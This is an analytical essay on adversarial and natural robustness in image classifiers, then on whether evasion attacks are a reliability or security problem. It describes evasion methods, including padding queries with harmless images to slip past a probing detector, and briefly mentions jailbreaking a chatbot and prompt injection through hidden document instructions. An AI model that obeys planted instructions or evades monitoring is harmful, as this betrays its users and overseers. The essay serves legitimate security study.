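In *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) ran this test in both directions. They trained ResNet-18 networks to sort ImageNet photographs into birds, dogs, insects, primates and fish. One network had ordinary training, another also trained on images with ten common alterations, including noise, blur, lower contrast and rotation, and several others trained on adversarial examples.

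Their robustness score is a model's accuracy on altered images divided by its accuracy on unaltered ones. The road-sign classifier, which is 97% accurate in clear weather, would score 0.93 in fog and 0.15 under attack. The table gives some of their results. The attack in the last row uses full knowledge of the network and follows the slope of its loss in several steps. The adversarially trained network in the last column was trained on attacks of this kind.

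| Alteration | Ordinary training | Trained on common alterations | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Blur | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Contrast | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Brightness | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Shifted position | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Mean of all ten alterations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Attack | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.42 |

Training on common alterations barely protected the networks against the attack. This is good evidence that these networks, at least, can become much more robust to natural changes without becoming harder to attack.

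Laugros and colleagues call the two kinds of robustness independent because adversarial training left the mean score at 0.85, but this evidence is weaker than their conclusion. The mean stayed the same only because gains on noise and blur cancelled losses on contrast, brightness and position, so a different list of alterations would have given a different mean. With four kinds of noise on the list and no change of contrast, adversarial training would have looked like a general improvement. The score also doesn't show any loss of accuracy on unaltered images, since it divides by that accuracy.

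### Noise, fog and spatial frequency

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, asked why the same training helps with some corruptions and hurts with others. They tested networks on CIFAR-10-C, a corrupted version of the CIFAR-10 test images. AutoAugment, in the last column, trains networks on images altered by a varied mixture of ordinary transformations. They removed its brightness and contrast changes because CIFAR-10-C includes both.

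| Images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96% | 87% | 97% |
| Shot noise (random grain) | 68% | 83% | 78% |
| Glass blur | 57% | 80% | 76% |
| Fog | 90% | 73% | 95% |
| Contrast | 82% | 77% | 95% |
| Average over corruptions | 77% | 81% | 86% |
| Mean corruption error (lower is better) | 100 | 108 | 64 |

Whether adversarial training helped overall depends on the summary measure. Average accuracy rose by 4 points, but the mean corruption error got worse. That measure averages the ratios of the network's error rates to those of a reference model, which here is the network with ordinary training instead of AlexNet. The ordinary network misclassified 5% of brightened images and the adversarially trained one 13%, a ratio of about 2.5. On shot noise the ratio was about 0.5. A loss of 8 points on an easy corruption therefore outweighs a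 gain of 15 points on a hard one.

Yin and colleagues propose an explanation based on spatial frequency. Any image can be written as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are gradual changes across the picture, such as a bright sky above a dark road, and high frequencies are fine detail that changes from one pixel to the next. Random noise has much more of its strength in the high frequencies than natural images do, and blur removes fine detail. Fog and lower contrast mostly alter the low frequencies. If adversarial training makes a network ignore fine detail and rely on gradual changes, it should make the network more robust to noise and blur but less robust to fog and lower contrast.

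To test this, they added one wave pattern at a time to images, always at the same strength. The ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained network was far less sensitive to high frequencies and slightly more sensitive to the lowest ones. Putting a filter that removes high frequencies in front of a network raised its accuracy from 68% to 74% on shot noise and lowered it from 90% to 82% on fog, as the explanation predicts.

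Another experiment contradicted the prediction. The researchers trained a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog, and accuracy on the thickest fog fell from 74% to 46%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies fairly easily but not low ones, because most of the content of natural images is in the low frequencies. This hypothesis is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. Frequency explains a good part of the pattern for noise and blur, but much less of it for fog.

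The same analysis shows why filtering out fine detail is a poor defence. Attacks on the ordinary network used more high-frequency change than natural images contain, and several researchers had proposed image compression as a defence for that reason. But when Yin and colleagues attacked the adversarially trained network, the successful changes were lower in frequency.

### How strongly to train

Until about 2021, most papers on the subject held that adversarial training doesn't help with common corruptions or makes them worse. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, point out that earlier researchers had mostly taken ready-made robust models, whose developers had chosen the attack limit to withstand attacks. They varied the limit instead. On CIFAR-10-C, a ResNet-18 network had these accuracies:

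- 74.6% with ordinary training;
- 82.7% with adversarial training at a limit of 1/255 per pixel value;
- 73.8% at the usual limit of 8/255.

Adversarial training improved accuracy on corrupted images only when the perturbation limit was small. Kireev and colleagues explain that raising the limit reduces accuracy on unaltered images, which eventually reduces accuracy on corrupted images too. At a limit of 1/255, the network lost less than 2 percentage points of accuracy on unaltered images. The older view is therefore out of date as a general claim, although it was roughly right about the models it was based on.

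It is surprising that such small changes help at all, because typical corruptions are about ten times larger in ℓ2 norm than the alterations used in training. Part of the reason may be the link that Ford and colleagues found between errors in noise and the distance to the nearest error. Moving the nearest error away from an image also tends to reduce errors further out. A network trained on noise of one fixed strength can become tuned to that strength and do worse on weaker noise. Adversarial training avoids this because it covers every alteration up to the limit.

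The gains were limited, and accuracy still fell on images with fog or altered contrast. On ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs in 100 classes, the best variant of adversarial training raised accuracy on corrupted images only from 47.5% to 48.8%. The strongest version of AugMix, a method that mixes ordinary image transformations, reached 59.3% without any attacks in training. Adding the same variant of adversarial training raised this to 61.1%, so the two methods can complement each other. But a developer who wanted only natural robustness would have started with AugMix rather than with the model that best resists attacks.

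### When the background changes

*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) examines shifts that separate an object from its usual surroundings, whereas artificial corruptions leave the scene unchanged. The paper distinguishes core features, which determine the label, from spurious features, which tend to accompany it. For a stop sign, the octagon is a core feature and the junction behind it is a spurious one.

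They argue that adversarial training can increase a model's reliance on spurious features. A simplified version of their linear model shows how. Suppose the correct output equals a core feature c, and that a spurious feature s has always equalled c in training. One model outputs c. Another outputs 0.5c + 0.5s. Both are right on all the training data. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε can move the output of a linear model by at most

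ε × √(sum of the squared weights)

This is ε for the first model and ε × √(0.25 + 0.25) ≈ 0.71ε for the second. Adversarial training therefore favors the second, which forces the attacker to split the budget between two features. If s stops following c in deployment, only the second model makes errors.

Whether using s brings an advantage depends on the kind of budget. With an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker can change every feature by ε at once, so the output can move by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That maximum is ε for both models, so using s brings no advantage unless s varies on a larger scale than c. If s = 3c, for example, a model that outputs s/3 moves by at most ε/3 under attack, and adversarial training will favour it even though it ignores the core feature.

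Moayeri and colleagues then tested twenty adversarially trained ResNets, ten with an ℓ2 budget and ten with an ℓ∞ budget. In one experiment, they used images of objects pasted onto new backgrounds, taken either from another image of the same class or from a random image. Accuracy was lower with the random backgrounds, and the drop was larger than in ordinary networks for nine of the ℓ2 models and five of the ℓ∞ models. The ResNet-50 with the largest ℓ2 budget lost 18.9% of its accuracy, against 9.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50. In a test with land birds and water birds, the gap in accuracy between matching and mismatched backgrounds was larger than in ordinary networks for all ten ℓ2 models and six of the ℓ∞ models.

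They also used ObjectNet, a collection of household objects that people photographed at home from unusual angles. Adversarially trained models kept a smaller fraction of their ImageNet accuracy there than ordinary models did, but about the same fraction on common corruptions. Moayeri and colleagues read this as a loss of robustness beyond the loss of ordinary accuracy, but the fraction is a doubtful measure. Taori and colleagues found that accuracy on ObjectNet falls on a straight line when plotted against ordinary accuracy. Unless that line passes through zero, the fraction changes with ordinary accuracy even if effective robustness doesn't. On the invented road-sign line 2x − 108, a classifier with 97% accuracy in clear weather keeps 89% of it in fog, and one with 92% keeps only 83%, though neither has any effective robustness. The pasted images are better evidence because only their backgrounds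 differ, whereas ObjectNet also changes the viewpoint.

The theorem has narrower assumptions than the experiments. It concerns linear regression with normally distributed data, and it describes the goal of adversarial training rather than what the training achieves with a limited number of examples. It also assumes that core and spurious features occupy separate parts of the input, but colour can be spurious yet inseparable from the object.

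Relying on a spurious feature can protect a model against small adversarial alterations, although such reliance is usually blamed for making models vulnerable to them. In a further experiment, Moayeri and colleagues gave most CIFAR-10 images in five classes a red tint and most of those in the other five a green one, in both training and test data. The more reliably the tint indicated the class, the better ordinary networks did under attack, because the tint was large enough to be hard for the attacker to erase. A model that relies on the tint can still fail badly when the tint changes.

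### Attacks after a shift

A model might also lose its resistance to attack when conditions change. Developers might measure the road-sign classifier's accuracy under attack in clear weather, but the same attack could succeed more often on photographs taken in fog. Most evaluations of defences do not test for this, because they take their test images from the training distribution.

*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested 706 robust image classifiers under 23 shifts in the images and 6 changes in the attack that the models had not been trained for. It reports that accuracy under attack fell severely when the images shifted. Some of that fall would have occurred without an attacker. A model that misclassifies a foggy photograph before the attack also counts as wrong afterwards, so harder images lower accuracy both with and without an attack.

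Models that resisted attack better on the original images usually did so on shifted ones too, and for many shifts the relation was nearly linear. Li and colleagues used it to predict that existing methods were unlikely to reach high robustness under shift, even if developers kept improving their scores on the original images. Because of this relation, the usual leaderboard helps predict which defence will resist attack best in new conditions, though its scores overstate how well. The relation doesn't show that resistance to attack improves accuracy in fog when nobody is attacking, because every image in the test was attacked.

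### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Adversarial training usually makes a model less accurate on unaltered inputs. In tests by Moayeri and colleagues, a ResNet-50 correctly classified 75.8% of unaltered ImageNet photographs after ordinary training and 54.5% after adversarial training with a perturbation limit of 8/255. Researchers disagree on whether this loss of accuracy is unavoidable.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a problem in which robustness conflicts with accuracy. In a version with numbers chosen for illustration, there are two equally common classes, +1 and −1. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. It also has 900 weak features, each normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0.1 for class +1 or −0.1 for class −1.

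A single weak feature is almost useless, since its sign matches the label only 54% of the time. Averaging 900 such features reduces the standard deviation to 1/30, which puts the mean of 0.1 three standard deviations from zero. The sign of the average is therefore right 99.9% of the time, so a classifier trained for accuracy will use the average.

Now suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.2. For an input of class +1, the attacker subtracts 0.2 from each weak feature, which moves their mean from 0.1 to −0.1. The classifier that uses the average is then right 0.1% of the time. A classifier that uses only the sign of the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, because a change of 0.2 can't turn +1 into −1.

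No cleverer classifier can escape the conflict. After the attack, most inputs of class +1 have a strong feature of +1 and weak features typical of class −1. Unaltered inputs with exactly this appearance also exist, namely the 5% of class −1 whose strong feature is wrong. A classifier that errs on only 1% of ordinary inputs can answer "+1" to at most a fifth of them, and it can't tell them apart from the attacked inputs. It therefore gets at most a fifth of those attacked inputs right. The same holds with the classes exchanged. In general, if p is the reliability of the strong feature and δ the ordinary error rate,

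accuracy under attack ≤ δ × p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, the limit is 19%. More training data can't raise it, because the limit comes from the distribution.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, reply that real images aren't like this. In several standard image collections, they found that images with different labels were much further apart than the usual attack limits. Suppose any two images with different labels differ by at least 0.2 on some pixel value, and the attacker may change each value by 8/255, or about 0.03. An altered image is then within 0.03 of its original and at least 0.17 from every image of another class. A classifier that always chose the class with the nearest possible image would make no errors, with or without an attack. On this view, the loss of accuracy comes from current training methods, and better ones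 could remove it.

Both mathematical arguments are sound, and they don't contradict each other because they assume different data. The first assumes that the attacker can make inputs of one class look like ordinary inputs of the other, while the second assumes a gap between the classes that prevents this. We don't know which assumption fits real photographs, and measuring distances between them doesn't resolve the question. In the first argument's constructed problem, two inputs from opposite classes will almost always differ by more than 0.4 on at least one of the 900 weak features, so a sample would look well separated even though the conflict is unavoidable. The answer depends on the distance between all the images that the two classes could produce, which nobody can measure from a sample.

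Bartoldson and colleagues found that some permitted alterations change what a picture shows, which is some evidence against a perfectly clean gap between classes. Even if a highly accurate and highly robust classifier exists, a training algorithm still has to find it. Schmidt and colleagues' result on how many examples robust classification can require suggests that this may take more data than anyone has collected, which seems to be the more practical obstacle.

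### Larger models and more data

In tests by Moayeri and colleagues, adversarial training reduced ordinary accuracy less in larger networks. At a limit of 8/255, accuracy fell by 28 points for a ResNet-18, 21 points for a ResNet-50 and 16 points for a wider version of ResNet-50. But the widest network still relied on backgrounds. When it was trained with the largest ℓ2 limit, its drop in accuracy on random backgrounds was 1.5 times that of its ordinary counterpart. Three networks from one family are a small basis for a trend, but they suggest that the loss of ordinary accuracy can shrink while the reliance on backgrounds remains.

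Extra data has improved each kind of robustness separately. Carmon and colleagues and Bartoldson and colleagues used it to raise accuracy under attack. Li and colleagues report that extra data, varied transformations of the training images and newer network designs can also improve resistance to attack after a shift. Kireev and colleagues cite the finding that training on a very large collection of captioned images made CLIP substantially more robust to several natural shifts, including common corruptions, but that finding doesn't cover attacks. A study would need to vary the amount of data and measure both kinds of robustness on the same models to show whether data improves them together.

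These experiments all date from 2019 to 2024 and study image recognition, so it would be a mistake to apply their numbers to language models. For instance, they can't show whether a language model that reasons for longer before answering becomes more robust to attackers, to ordinary misspellings, or to both.

### From correlation to classification

Developers have reason to measure natural and adversarial robustness separately, because a network trained on ten common alterations still failed under attack, and adversarially trained networks did worse on foggy images. Where a study has established a relation between two scores, such as robustness to attack before and after a shift in the data, one score can help predict the other for similar models, but the relation may not hold for other models.

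Resistance to evasion doesn't come with natural robustness, but that alone doesn't make evasion a security problem. In the same experiments, robustness to noise doesn't come with robustness to low contrast either, and nobody concludes that low contrast is a security problem.

A strong correlation wouldn't settle the matter either. Thicker steel makes a door last longer and also makes it harder to break down, but burglary is still a security matter, and the owner would still want to know who might try to break in and with what tools. Developers can use the experiments to decide which tests to run and to learn which training methods have side effects. Whether a successful evasion counts as unreliability or as a breach depends on what those words mean, which accuracy figures alone can't establish.

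## Is evasion a failure of reliability or a breach of security?

Under attack, the road-sign classifier misreads 850 of 1,000 photographs. A reliability engineer can point out that the model would have given the same wrong answers if the same alterations had occurred by accident. A security engineer can reply that they almost never occur by accident, and that an attacker can repeat them. The two engineers can accept each other's facts, but they disagree about which facts should decide who tests for such errors, who is responsible for them and how to prevent them.

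### The argument for reliability

The case for treating evasion as a failure of reliability has four premises:

1. The error belongs to the function that the model learned, whether or not anyone looks for it.
2. The attacker sends only inputs that the system is meant to accept.
3. Similar errors occur without an attacker.
4. The remedy is better training, not a patch.

If all four hold, an attacker does no more than an unusually thorough tester would, and developers should treat a successful evasion like any other wrong answer within the intended use.

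Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023) classify adversarial examples as a reliability problem in *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, a catalogue of checks for developers and auditors. The German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS first published it in German in 2021. The guideline places adversarial examples under robustness, one of five risk areas within reliability. Someone may design such an input as an attack, but the guideline describes adversarial examples as "generally an expression of model weaknesses" that also matter outside attacks.

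The reasoning depends on what the catalogue calls the application boundary, the level of disturbance up to which the AI component should still process an input correctly. A photograph of a stop sign with a few slightly altered pixels lies inside the boundary, so a model that misreads it has failed. Outside the boundary, for example if snow completely covers the sign, the system only has to detect that it can't give a meaningful answer.

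The catalogue does include some security considerations. One of its examples is a face-recognition system that accepts a photograph held up to the camera. Having the AI application check for blinking counts as a robustness measure, but adding an infrared camera belongs to a separate dimension called "safety and security" because the camera is outside the AI component. Developers must also estimate how often each disturbance will occur. They can measure this for sensor noise. For adversarial examples, the catalogue suggests looking at whether the public can reach the system.

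### Answers to the four premises

The premise about the learned function is true, but it is also true of ordinary software bugs. Suppose a program copies each file it opens into a space in memory that is too small for some files. The fault exists from the day someone writes the code, but it may do no harm for years, until an attacker builds a file that exploits it. People still treat the bug as a security matter. *Summoning Demons* (2017) looked for bugs of this kind in machine-learning software. It assumes an attacker who can read the source code and controls some of the inputs, and who wants to corrupt the program's outputs silently instead of taking over the computer. As in an evasion attack, the victim would see a wrong answer from a program that seems to be working.

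*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a taxonomy by researchers at Microsoft and Harvard, supports the second premise. It records whether the attacker in each of eleven kinds of attack violates the traditional technical notion of access or authorisation. Attacks that alter an input are classed as involving no violation, since the attacker needs no special privileges and submits an image just as a legitimate user would. But seven of the eleven attacks are classed this way, including data poisoning and copying a model through its public interface. If permitted inputs made an attack a reliability problem, those two would be reliability problems as well, which few people would accept.

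The premise is also false in some cases. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) recounts how two fraudsters got past a Chinese face-recognition system in 2018 to issue fake tax invoices. They used a deepfake app to turn photographs into lifelike moving images, then used a modified phone to bypass the camera and feed the images to the system by a route its designers had never intended for input.

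Ford and colleagues' work on noise is good evidence that many adversarial examples are related to the ordinary errors models make without an attacker. But similar failures can still call for different treatment. A ticket website may crash because too many fans log in at once or because someone floods it with fake requests. The server fails the same way in both cases, but engineers treat the flood as an attack on availability. Error rates can also be very different, as Szegedy and colleagues found when they compared random noise with designed distortions.

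The premise about the remedy is half right. Eykholt and colleagues trained an image network on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way, and a white-box attack reduced its accuracy from 93.07% to 2.25%. Adversarial training raised accuracy under the same attack to 51.59%, but the network still misclassified nearly half of the attacked images, and its accuracy on unaltered images fell to 82.60%. Retraining was also only a partial remedy in the Go experiments, where it mostly helped KataGo against attacks it had already encountered.

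Some remedies don't involve training. Eykholt and colleagues describe how researchers at Silent Break Security found that Proofpoint, an email security company, was writing its model's scores into the headers of the emails it scanned. The researchers sent a large number of emails, used the scores to train a copy of the model, and used the copy to design emails that got past the original. Removing the scores from the headers, which most software companies would call a patch, would have made this harder without changing the model's parameters.

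Of the four premises, the one about similar errors supports the reliability side most strongly, because it gives developers a reason to care about adversarial examples even if nobody will ever attack their product. It does not justify ignoring attackers, however.

### The argument for security

The opposing case has three premises:

1. An adversary searches, adapts and repeats, so failure rates from ordinary use no longer predict harm.
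2. A successful evasion violates the integrity of the system's behaviour.
3. Defence needs a threat model and controls outside the model.

"A cat will not try to fool an ML model," write Yuan, Apruzzese and Conti (2024), in *Multi-SpacePhish*, whereas an attacker will actively try to evade a detector. A small calculation shows how much difference this can make. Suppose a system fails on one input in a million and handles 100,000 ordinary uses a year. The expected number of failures is

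100,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.1 a year

or one in ten years. An attacker who finds an input that fails can submit it whenever it is useful, and it fails every time. If a is the share of uses that come from attackers, s their success rate, p the ordinary failure rate and N the number of uses, the expected number of failures is

N × [(1 − a) × p + a × s]

With a = 0.001 and s = 1, this is about 100 a year. Attackers, who account for one use in a thousand, have raised the number of failures a thousandfold. The developers can estimate p from a test set drawn from ordinary use, but they cannot estimate a or s that way, because both depend on what an attacker stands to gain and how hard the attacker is willing to work.

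Finding the input may be difficult. Someone trying inputs at random would need a million attempts on average, which is ten years of the system's normal traffic. Attackers need fewer because they use the system's answers to guide the search. Vassilev and colleagues report that black-box attacks typically take fewer than 1,000 queries, which gives an idea of the reduction, although their figure is for altering a given input, not for finding one rare failure.

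A defender of the reliability view can reply that natural faults repeat too. The figure of 0.1 assumes that failures are scattered at random over all uses. If the one sign in a million that the classifier misreads stands at a busy junction, every car that passes will misread it, and the failure rate from the test set will badly underestimate the harm there. Adaptation, rather than repetition alone, therefore distinguishes an attack from a fault. The junction doesn't change in response when developers retrain the classifier on photographs of it, but an attacker can look for a new way to confuse the classifier. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner got around seven of nine defences that a leading conference had accepted in 2018, by adapting their attacks to the way the defences worked.

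### Whose integrity?

The second premise depends heavily on what "integrity" means. Siva Kumar and colleagues define it as an assurance that only authorised parties can modify the system, but they list attacks that alter an input as violations of integrity. Someone who adds noise to an X-ray modifies the X-ray and leaves the system that reads it unchanged, so by that definition evasion shouldn't be on the list.

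Vassilev and colleagues' broader reason, that the attacker makes the system perform against its intended objectives, covers the sticker on the road sign. But fog has the same effect on a classifier, so by this reasoning fog would harm integrity too. *SoK* (2021), a survey of research on the governance of machine learning, does list accidental failures, such as a gradual change in the data, alongside poisoning and evasion as causes of the same integrity risk.

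A definition of integrity that counts the sticker but not the fog would have to say that a system loses integrity only when a person improperly influences its behaviour. That definition is reasonable, and probably close to what most security engineers have in mind. But whether the influence is improper depends on either the person's intent or what the person was allowed to do, so one of those has to settle the classification before integrity can.

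### Controls outside the model

The third premise is easier to test. Most attackers have to probe a system before they can evade it, and Eykholt and colleagues tested whether a defender could detect this probing. Their attacks sent a series of almost identical images to a network, and a detector raised an alarm when a new image resembled one of the last 50. They ran 100 white-box attacks on each of two networks and found that robust training and monitoring each made the other more useful. With ordinary training, 41 attacks succeeded before the alarm, compared with only 7 with adversarial training, because the attack needed more attempts and the detector had more chances to catch it.

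Attackers can adapt to this defence as well. When they sent 35 rounds of harmless images between attempts, their successes against the adversarially trained network rose from 7 to 25, and with longer gaps nearly every attack succeeded. Sending the extra images takes time or money. Attackers who underestimate how far back the detector's memory goes will probably get caught, while overestimating it means sending more harmless images than necessary. But an attacker who searches on a copy of the model, as in the Proofpoint case, doesn't need to send the original a run of near-identical queries. Eykholt and colleagues concede that once an attacker has a working adversarial example, only a robust model helps.

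Controls outside the model can improve reliability as well as security. In fog, for example, a self-driving car can use a second sensor or hand over to the driver. But limiting queries or blocking an account makes sense only against someone who would otherwise keep trying. If a problem calls for such measures, that is evidence that it has a security side, though it doesn't show that the problem is only one of security.

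### What real attackers do

How much the argument for security matters for a particular product depends on a and s, and therefore on what attackers do. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm involving AI. They found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or from the use of gradients, the slopes that laboratory attacks follow to find the most damaging change.

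They then studied a security company's phishing detector in daily use. The 100 altered phishing pages that Vassilev and colleagues mention come from this study. Most of the pages that the detector could not classify with confidence were simply unlike anything in its training set. The altered pages used tricks that people have known for decades.

Apruzzese and colleagues also examined a 2021 competition in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-place team used 608 and was the first. Both relied only on what they knew about phishing. Research papers usually measure the effort of an attack in queries, which leaves out the hours people spend on it. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave any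 cost in dollars.

The title of Apruzzese and colleagues' paper goes further than their evidence. Near the end of their conference slides, they ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer "We cannot prove it (yet)". An incident database contains only what someone noticed and reported, so it misses the most successful evasions, which nobody notices. Later papers have repeated the claim more often than they have tested it. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) and *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) both cite work by Apruzzese and colleagues on this point, so they don't count as separate searches that found no gradient use. The 2026 paper does add a reason to expect little use of gradients against network intrusion detection systems. Outsiders can't see such a model's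 parameters or send it queries, so an attacker would do better to make simple changes blindly.

An attacker can search for a way to evade a model without computing gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could try random changes to a file, keep whichever works best and start again from there. This is slower than using gradients, but it doesn't require knowledge of the model's parameters.

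A larger study of phishing confirms that simple changes work. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 451,514 real phishing pages from July 2021 to July 2023 and ran them through detectors that compare a page's appearance with that of known brands. They reviewed 6,000 misses by hand, 1,000 for each of six detectors. For the four detectors that look for logos, between 35% and 76% of the misses involved a visible change, such as removing, recolouring or moving the logo. In the other misses the logo looked much like the genuine one, and the review can't show how many of those pages contained a computed alteration.

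Attackers also get past whole systems, not only single models. *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails* (Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, 2025) analysed phishing messages that employees of five companies had reported over ten months, all of which had passed every security layer in place. The sample can't show how often this happens, because it leaves out messages that the filters stopped and those that no employee recognised.

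This evidence supports the claim that people adapt to filters when money is at stake. It gives much less support to the threat model behind most of the research, in which the attacker makes tiny changes to every pixel. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) had already said it was unclear how that threat model applies to real deployments. The field studies also come from phishing, where attackers profit directly from getting past the detector, so they provide little evidence about road signs, where most people would earn nothing by causing a misreading.

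### Two intermediate views

One compromise is to assign the weakness to reliability and its exploitation to security. Software engineers already distinguish a vulnerability, which is a flaw in a product, from an exploit, which is a way of using that flaw. The Fraunhofer catalogue comes close to this view when it describes adversarial examples as model weaknesses and reserves the term "adversarial attack" for those that someone designs on purpose. On this account, the classifier's 850 errors are a reliability problem, and security becomes involved only when someone attaches something to a sign to fool the classifier.

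Security staff look for vulnerabilities before anyone exploits them and decide which ones are urgent. Every classifier makes errors, and the developers can't treat each one as a vulnerability. To pick out the ones that matter, they need a threat model to determine which errors an attacker could reach and would profit from. So the compromise correctly describes who repairs the model, but security staff also have a role before any attack.

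The other compromise divides the cases by intent. Siva Kumar and colleagues distinguish intentional failures, which an active adversary causes to reach a goal, from unintentional ones, which they describe as threats to the system's safety. The unintentional failures include distribution shifts, common corruptions such as fog or noise, and "natural adversarial examples", which are unaltered inputs that a model gets wrong and that researchers find by searching for hard cases. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) adopts the same division, and the European Union's AI Act draws a similar line.

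Dividing failures by intent is easy to explain to lawyers and engineers, which was one purpose of the division. But it classifies events rather than weaknesses. A photograph that the classifier misreads is an unintentional failure if a researcher comes across it, and an intentional one if a fraudster finds it and submits it. Siva Kumar and colleagues also mention a stop sign knocked down by the wind, as a more realistic danger than one altered by an attacker. Someone could take the same sign down on purpose, and a passing car would meet the same empty post. Developers have to decide what to test before a product is released, when there are no such events to classify.

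### Seven hard cases

Both sides and both compromises rely on some test for whether a failure is a security matter. The table applies four such tests to seven invented cases.

| Case | Does someone intend the error? | Does someone do what they may not? | Does it harm a security aim? | What would help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow covers part of a road sign | No | No | Only if any wrong behaviour counts | Training on snowy signs |
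| A prankster puts a sticker on the sign | No, it is a joke for passers-by | Yes, towards the road authority | Unclear | Training on stickers; cleaning the sign |
| A saboteur puts on an identical sticker | Yes | Yes, towards the road authority | Yes, integrity | The same, and watching for the next attempt |
| A loan applicant games a credit score | Partly: the applicant wants a high score, accurate or not | Not if every statement is true | Doubtful | Better choice of data; checks on documents |
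| A person covers their face for privacy | Yes | Depends on the place | The operator loses a match; the person keeps a secret | Perhaps nothing |
| A user talks a chatbot out of its rules | Yes | Breaks the terms of use, with a valid account | Depends on the answer | Training; filters; monitoring |
| A document contains hidden instructions for an assistant that reads it | Yes | Yes, its writer has no right to direct the assistant | Yes, if the assistant leaks data or acts for the writer | Training; limits on what the assistant may do alone |

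The main weakness of intent as a criterion is that it is often unknown. In the example of the two stickers, the photographs and the error are the same, so the manufacturer couldn't assign the case to the right department until someone caught the culprit. Of the 1,000 missed pages that Ji and colleagues reviewed for one detector, 194 carried an outdated logo. The attackers may have chosen old logos because they get past the detector, or they may have copied the pages years ago and never updated them.

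Intent is also a poor guide to whether there is an error at all. Suppose the loan applicant closes some unused credit cards just to raise the score. If this doesn't make repayment more likely, the lender's model now overrates the applicant. Paying off a debt for the same purpose also raises the score, but in that case the higher score is accurate.

Intent also does not show who is in the right. Siva Kumar and colleagues include specially printed glasses that defeat face recognition in their list of attacks, but someone who wears them to avoid being tracked might well regard the tracking as the attack.

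The **authorisation** criterion excludes most evasion, because the attacker usually sends only inputs that the system would accept from anyone. Putting the stickers on the road sign is an offence against the road authority, and it would be the same offence if every car read the sign correctly. The criterion works best for the hidden instructions. The user asked the assistant to read the document, so the input is permitted. But the document's writer has no right to instruct the assistant, and the attack succeeds by making the assistant treat text it should only read as commands to carry out. Such cases are better judged by what a person may control than by what they may send. Legal tests of authorisation can give different results.

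**Security harm.** Whether snow or fog harms integrity depends on the definition of integrity. The same trick can also cause different harms. A user who talks a shop's chatbot into swearing embarrasses the shop, but one who uses the same trick to get another customer's address breaches confidentiality. This criterion helps in deciding which problems to deal with first, but it sorts them by their consequences rather than by the methods that caused them.

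If we classify evasion by its remedy, the answer changes with the technology. Even if a new training method made classifiers immune to stickers, a person who used stickers to try to fool them would still be a saboteur. A shared remedy also doesn't show a shared cause. Ji and colleagues added 103 logo images to the reference list of the detector Phishpedia and retrained it, and its detection rate for brands on the list rose from 74% to 88%. The longer list helps whether an attacker picked an unusual logo on purpose or by accident. The criterion also assumes that evasion needs a remedy, but when a person covers their face to avoid recognition, a system that fails to recognise them may be working as a decent society would want.

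The criteria conflict because they concern different things. Intent and authorisation concern what a person did, harm concerns the result, and the remedy concerns what to do next. None describes the weakness, which is the same whether a prankster or a saboteur places the sticker. It therefore seems a mistake to look for one criterion that assigns each case to a single category. The saboteur's sticker exposes a reliability problem and is also a security incident, and the manufacturer has to deal with both.

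### What the classification changes

Whether evasion is classed as a reliability or a security problem still has practical effects, which show first in testing. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian et al., 2024) describes how safety engineers would assess a driverless regional train. They regard "lack of robustness" as too broad to measure, so they break it down into specific conditions, such as fog or heavy rain. For each condition they write a requirement that the system either meets or fails, and the results become evidence that an auditor can check. Developers could add a fixed set of stickers to such a list, but a saboteur could use one that isn't on it.

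A security test needs people who try to defeat the current system, and who try again after each change to the model or its defences. A pass is also weaker evidence than in a reliability test, because it shows only that this team didn't succeed with the time and knowledge it had.

The label also affects who is responsible for handling evasion. Developers normally deal with reliability before release. Security also involves the staff who monitor the system in use and respond to incidents. Siva Kumar and colleagues report that Microsoft used their taxonomy to change its development process. Its machine-learning engineers now have a threat model to work through before deployment, and its incident responders have a standard way to classify reported weaknesses.

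Either label, reliability failure or security breach, can serve as an excuse. If a sticker makes a model misread a road sign, a manufacturer that calls the error an attack may escape blame for it, even though a shadow could have caused the same error. If the manufacturer calls it a reliability problem, it may retrain the model without investigating who put up the sticker or whether there are more.

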